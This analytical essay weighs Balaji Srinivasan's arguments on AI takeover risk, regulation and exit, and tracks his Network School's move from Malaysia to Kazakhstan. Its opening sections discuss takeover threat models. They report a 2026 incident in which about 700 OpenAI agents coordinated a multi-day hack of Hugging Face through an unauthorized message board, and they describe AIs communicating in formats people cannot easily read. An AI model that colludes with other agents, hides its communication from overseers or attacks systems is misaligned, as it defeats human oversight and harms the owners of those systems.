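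An AI that wanted to do without people would have to dig up ore, build data centres and generators, and defend them all against attack. Srinivasan thought this would take hundreds of millions of robots. The need for these robots remains his best argument. Robots have improved since 2023, but no fleet in 2026 comes near that number or could do that work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Anthropic's latest public model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but even he leaves physical work out of the comparison. Srinivasan himself has become less sure that the physical world is the hard part, arguing in April 2026 that physical tasks are easier to automate than digital ones.

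If an AI can't replace people, it would have to make them obey. Srinivasan thinks this is very hard because each person has separate interests. He said an employee, unlike a person's own hand, will refuse to do something ruinous. A chief executive and one employee can each win or lose, which gives four possible outcomes. With *n* people there are 2ⁿ outcomes, which is more than a million for 20 people. In many of them, some people gain by betraying the rest. Startups give their employees shares so that everyone wins together, but even that doesn't always work.

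An employer doesn't have to search through every possible outcome, even though the number of outcomes grows very fast. Armies and large companies use wages and orders to direct hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom never see the whole plan. An AI with money could hire people for jobs that each looked harmless on its own.

AIs may also work more easily with one another than with people. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had organized it on an unauthorized message board. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 700 of them pursued goals that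 none could have reached alone.

The incident is hard to describe as amplified intelligence, since the agents weren't carrying out a person's plan. They also did damage without a robot or a hypnotized human. They still ran on hardware that people owned and powered, so the incident doesn't refute Srinivasan's point about mining and building. But an off switch helps only if someone knows to use it, and these agents kept going for days.

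### Could people lose out without an attack?

When Srinivasan asked what would do the killing, Labenz gave his example of species that die out because their habitat changes. Srinivasan called this economic disruption.

Labenz then described how AI might take control from people. One AI would plan and many specialized AIs would carry out the work, passing information to one another as long strings of numbers that people can't easily read. People could insist that the AIs use ordinary language so that someone could follow their work, but this would slow the AIs down and put their owners at a disadvantage. Over ten years or a hundred, more and more people would become unnecessary. Labenz didn't predict this, but he thought it likely enough to take very seriously.

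Srinivasan summed up the argument fairly and agreed with it at least as far as massive disruption, saying, "I actually think that will happen." But he placed that disruption in the "normal world", along with job losses and shifts in power, and used the word "existential" only for a machine that sets out to kill everyone. Labenz agreed that job losses alone wouldn't end humanity.

Srinivasan's question about actuators assumes an attacker. But a bird can die because its forest was cleared for a farm, even though no one meant to kill it. The actuators are tractors, and their drivers are doing their jobs. Similarly, if AI companies outbid people for land and electricity, ordinary builders and power companies could do the physical work. Srinivasan can fairly reply that this would be slow and visible, so people would have time to stop it. But stopping it would require many people to give up something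 profitable at the same time, and he himself argues, with his 2ⁿ argument, that getting many people to act together is hard.

### The killer AI he does worry about

Srinivasan does think one kind of AI is dangerous now, the drones he calls "killer AI". He writes that image generators and chatbots are the wrong thing to worry about. Drones give AI a way to act in the physical world, which he thinks it otherwise lacks. Unlike employees, they have no interests of their own and will destroy themselves on command.

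Drones and chatbots are less distinct than he suggests, because a chatbot that can send instructions to a drone has an actuator. In the same 2023 interview, Labenz said the American drone maker Skydio was adding a model that could turn a spoken instruction, such as to survey a bridge, into a plan for the drone's flight software. Srinivasan said this made sense.

His main safeguard is the private key. He expects each drone to obey only commands signed with the right key, so that no single AI could seize them all. This would help against an outsider, as long as nobody breaks the cipher or tricks the people who hold the keys, but not against an AI that a drone's owner had put in charge. An army that wants thousands of drones to act together also has a good reason to put them under one command, which would give a single AI control of the whole fleet. In 2023 Srinivasan thought there might be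 enough connected drones for an AI to use in 5, 10 or 15 years.

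## Why does he oppose state control of AI, and what does he propose instead?

Srinivasan expects that people can keep AI under control, so it matters who controls it. He is sure it shouldn't be officials in Washington or Beijing. He explained why on the Cognitive Revolution podcast in December 2023, six weeks after President Biden signed an executive order that set reporting rules for the largest AI models.

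He argued that governments want to control AI and care little about safety, and that their record on pandemics, war and nuclear power proves it. He also thought that small rules set precedents and then grow, so a rule for only the largest models would become a "software FDA", a regulator that approves AI systems before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

Srinivasan also suggested a motive for seeking state control. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, journalists and screenwriters, a group he calls "Blue America" because it leans Democratic. He expected them to demand protection, as factory workers did when their jobs went to China. They would use AI safety as the excuse, and people who sincerely worried about AI would be their "useful idiots".

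This motive could explain a rule about who may give medical advice, but it poorly explains a threshold on computing power, which protects no profession.

### The record he cites

Srinivasan's main example is COVID-19. He said the US government "literally funded the COVID virus in Wuhan", adding "credibly alleged". The National Institutes of Health did fund research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but nobody has shown that this research produced the virus. Srinivasan sees possible signs of engineering in its genetic sequence. Many virologists think the virus came from animals sold at a Wuhan market. US intelligence agencies disagree about its origin, and most have low confidence in their conclusions. If the virus did escape from a laboratory, that would be a reason to inspect dangerous research more strictly as well as to distrust the governments that funded it.

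He said the country got nuclear weapons but not cheap nuclear power, and he blamed the rule that radiation exposure must be as low as reasonably achievable. If a reactor becomes cheaper to run, its owner can reasonably afford more protection, so the rule can require the owner to spend the savings on it, and nuclear power never undercuts its rivals. The rule does have this flaw, but high interest rates and slowing demand for electricity also led companies to cancel reactors in the 1970s and 1980s.

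His third example was the risk of nuclear war over eastern Ukraine, which he blamed on Washington, although it was Russia that invaded.

These examples show that officials can make terrible mistakes and keep their jobs, but not that they are indifferent to safety. Srinivasan also left out successes such as airline travel, which federal regulators supervise closely and which is much safer per mile than driving.

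### Why the FDA?

Srinivasan criticized the FDA before he took an interest in AI regulation. If a drug regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims are easy to find and the agency takes the blame. If it delays a drug that would save 5,000 lives a year by two years, 10,000 people die, but their families rarely know that the drug would have saved them. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

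Srinivasan had argued on Twitter that for every thalidomide, many people had died because of slow drug approvals. He deleted his tweets in January 2017, when he was a candidate to lead the FDA. President Trump chose Scott Gottlieb, a doctor and former FDA official, instead.

Thalidomide is an awkward example for him. The sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but few were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it. The FDA's response to COVID-19 is a better example. In February 2020 its emergency rules stopped many laboratories from using their own coronavirus tests, and the kits the government had sent out were faulty.

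Delaying AI could also lead to deaths, for example by keeping cheap medical advice from people who can't afford a doctor. But the case for checks before release is stronger for AI than for drugs. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and its maker can withdraw it, whereas an AI model can harm people who have never used it, and nobody can recall open weights. However, nobody has a test of model safety as good as the clinical trials drug regulators can rely on, so a software FDA might delay models without learning much about them.

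### What the 2023 order required

The order required companies to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They had to report on the training, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. They didn't need permission to train or release anything, so the 10²⁶ threshold wasn't a "compute ban", as Srinivasan called it. Even a critic of the order, Chilson (2024) of the Abundance Institute, told a House committee only that its likely effect was "to add regulatory burdens".

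His worry that the rule would spread was better founded. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. It also estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing four- or fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, the largest models would have reached the threshold in about 14 months, so the rule would soon have covered every leading laboratory even if no one amended it.

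Srinivasan compared the threshold to the first US income tax form, which affected only the rich. The tax is a fair example of a small rule growing, since its top rate rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918. But the AI threshold had no chance to grow, because Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed.

### Do safety advocates worship the state?

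Srinivasan said that many safety advocates think of themselves as atheists but treat "GOV as GOD". He said Democrats worship a state with endless money and Republicans worship its army. He called the state a "dead god" and pointed out that interest on the national debt now exceeded defence spending. He also said California had spent $100 billion on a railway without laying any track. The $100 billion was roughly the project's estimated cost, and California had spent about a tenth of that.

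He seems to describe a government too weak to build a railway but strong enough to stifle an industry. He explained this by saying that Washington would have "more power over fewer people" as other countries, and some American states, stopped obeying it.

Srinivasan's picture of his opponents is unfair to many of them. Labenz, for example, calls himself a libertarian on almost every issue. He worried that AI might be unlike earlier technologies and might become too powerful too quickly for people to adapt.

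Advocates can argue for regulation without believing that governments are wise. They can argue that a company that stops to test its model may lose customers to one that doesn't, while strangers bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. Each company might prefer that all of them slowed down, but none can do it alone without risking its customers, whereas a government can require all of them to slow down.

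Srinivasan's best reply is that no government can bind everyone. He said that a law needs "guys with guns" to enforce it and that other countries have their own. The leading laboratories are all American, so the US government could slow the most advanced work by itself. But Chinese developers are only months behind, so a US rule might not gain much time without an agreement with China.

He went much further on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. He said some of its members were heading towards AI terrorism, and that people who campaign for a pause in AI development were "1 step" away from it. He gave no evidence for either claim.

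### The OpenAI board crisis

Effective altruism was in the news because of OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a lack of "consistent candor", as Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* recounts. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. In a post quoted by Roberts (2023) in Fortune, Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, wrote that if this was a safety coup, the board had "torched $80B of value".

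Srinivasan warned that a company run from one place was a single point of failure, and that what had happened to Altman could happen to any OpenAI customer, according to CoinGape's *Balaji Srinivasan Calls for Decentralized AI After Sam Altman’s Termination* (2023). He wanted decentralized technology and "independence from statist ideology". His practical point is good, because a business that runs an open model on its own computers can keep using it whatever happens to the developer. His complaint about statism is odd, since OpenAI's board was private and no government had told it to act.

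Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Srinivasan told Cognitive Revolution that the employees' stake in an $80 billion company had helped them act together. According to DailyAI, Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, also concluded that the real power lay with Altman, the employees and Microsoft.

If they are right, a board whose legal duty was to humanity couldn't overrule people who stood to make a lot of money. Safety advocates can reasonably conclude that companies need outside supervision, which is the opposite of what Srinivasan wants.

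### What he wants instead

Srinivasan proposes a "freedom to compute", with open-source AI and no limits on computing power. He also wants free speech on decentralized social media and free payments in cryptocurrency. He doesn't think technologists can rely on existing governments to protect the freedom to compute, and has said that anyone "really serious about technology" needs their "own sovereignty".

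Until they have it, they can move to a friendlier country. If developers trained their models in India, as he hopes, American copyright owners would have to sue them in Indian courts. As precedents, he said that early film-makers went to southern California partly to get away from Thomas Edison's patents, and that Spotify survived the record companies partly because it was European.

Both groups gained time and bargaining power by being far away, but neither escaped the law. Spotify agreed to pay for its music. Edison's patent trust fell after a US federal court ruled against it in 1915, so the film-makers owed some of their freedom to the state. India may not cooperate. In December 2025 a government committee there proposed allowing AI developers to train on copyrighted work but requiring them to pay royalties for it. Anyone training a leading model in India also needs advanced chips, whose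 export the US government controls.

For rules that cross borders, he suggests blockchains, which can enforce contracts and property rights without a government. A blockchain could hold an AI's payment until the AI delivers the agreed work. But it couldn't stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen, because that person doesn't need to sign a contract.

### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, shares much of Srinivasan's distrust of central power but is more worried about AI. In *My techno-optimism*, a November 2023 essay, he proposed d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive or decentralized. Developers would prioritize technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, over those that help attackers. Srinivasan's balance of power would need such defences.

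He also doubted that the balance would last. Ethereum's developers had tried for years to stop any one program from running most of the network. The market didn't solve the problem, and it took deliberate effort to cut the leading program's share from more than 70 percent to less than 45 percent. He feared that the strongest superintelligent AIs might pull ahead quickly, leaving no one able to restore the balance. He also worried that even if the AIs stayed balanced, people might end up as their pets.

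In January 2025 Buterin went on to suggest that if weaker measures such as legal liability failed, industrial AI chips could require weekly approval from three international bodies, an idea Srinivasan would surely reject. Withholding approval would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, giving people time to prepare. The approval would apply to every chip or to none, so nobody could use it to punish one country or company.

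Buterin reviewed the network state in 2022. He liked the idea of communities trying out new ways to live, but thought Srinivasan gave founders too much power and worried that only the rich would benefit. He also argued that exit by itself couldn't stabilize global politics or provide things everyone needs. AI safety may be one of those things, since people who move to a new community can still be harmed by a dangerous AI built elsewhere. The two men are still on good terms, and Venis found Buterin advertised as a speaker at Srinivasan's 2025 conference in Singapore.

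### Did the software FDA arrive?

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that asked AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. TechRadar described the order as "more or less demanding" this access. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, insisted that the order would not become an "FDA for AI", because it expressly forbids a new licensing scheme.

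Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

This is close to what Srinivasan predicted, but worse in one respect. The FDA publishes its standards, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, complains that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

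His explanation of how it would happen was less accurate. He expected Democrats to build the system out of Biden's order, but a Republican president who had revoked that order created new controls after a jump in AI capabilities. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a letter published by the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, traces the new order to Anthropic's Mythos model, which was much better than earlier models at finding security flaws. The letter calls the order "a reasonable compromise", though its writer has often argued against heavy regulation. Officials may well have wanted control, but they also had a real safety problem to deal with.

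Srinivasan's prediction about the industry has also failed so far. He thought San Francisco might become the AI equivalent of Xerox PARC, the laboratory that pioneered much of the personal computer while other companies profited from it. He considered the city a bad place to develop AI because it was the most Democratic in the country. Three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic are still based there, and their public models are still ahead of China's best open ones. He can argue that Biden's order didn't last long enough to do much damage and that the new controls are only six months old.

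### The Network School moves

Srinivasan has tested exit himself. In 2024 he opened the Network School in a hotel in Forest City, a largely empty Chinese development in southern Malaysia. It combined a startup incubator with classes, shared meals and a gym, according to CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026). Rooms started at about $1,500 a month. The first group had 128 people, and the school later housed several hundred at a time. Srinivasan wrote in an announcement that Venis quotes that the school's purpose was "bootstrapping a startup society capable of bootstrapping other startup societies".

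In July 2026, people on social media claimed that the school had helped Israelis enter Malaysia, which has no diplomatic relations with Israel and admits Israelis only with special permission. Immigration officers inspected the campus and found that members had valid documents. AsiaOne's *Network School founder says immigration probe at tech commune is a risk* (2026) reports that Srinivasan warned that investigations based on anonymous claims could make it harder for Malaysia to become a technology hub.

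The local council closed the school anyway, revoking its licence on 21 July and ordering it to stop work the next day, ten days after the council's first inspection. The official reasons, according to The Star's *Johor authorities revoke Network School's business licences* (2026), were that the school had no business licence for one of its units, was using another for activities that its office licence didn't cover, and had put up a sign that didn't match the approved design. A state official told The Star that the school had not appealed nearly a week later.

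These violations may have been real, but they probably weren't the only reason. The school had operated in Forest City since 2024, and the inspections began only after the public complaints. Some critics had said that the ideas in *The Network State* threatened Malaysian sovereignty. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (2026), the state's chief minister said no company could be "placed above the sovereignty of the country's laws" and told agencies to look more closely at companies' funding and the "narratives" they promoted. Srinivasan could fairly see this as officials using minor rules to gain control.

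Network School Kazakhstan officially opened on 4 September, about six weeks after the Malaysian closure, according to Astana TV's *Network School Астанада ресми түрде іске қосылды* (2026). Astana Hub reported that the ceremony took place at Alem.ai, an AI centre in the capital, with the minister for AI present. Srinivasan and the prime minister had discussed AI projects, training for specialists and a technology hub outside the capital, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov Discusses with Founder of Network School Prospects*. Kemelova's *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch* (2026) reports that in November President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev welcomed the new branch and thanked Srinivasan for supporting an AI film festival.

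Exit worked in the sense that one government closed the school and another welcomed it within weeks. Srinivasan has some bargaining power because he can choose among states that want his money and his members, but, as CTech points out, he still depends on whichever one he chooses. He is also still within reach of AI regulation, because Tokayev signed a law on AI in November 2025. The school's members could take their laptops to Astana, but moving would be much harder for a company that trains large models, because nobody can move a large data centre in six weeks.
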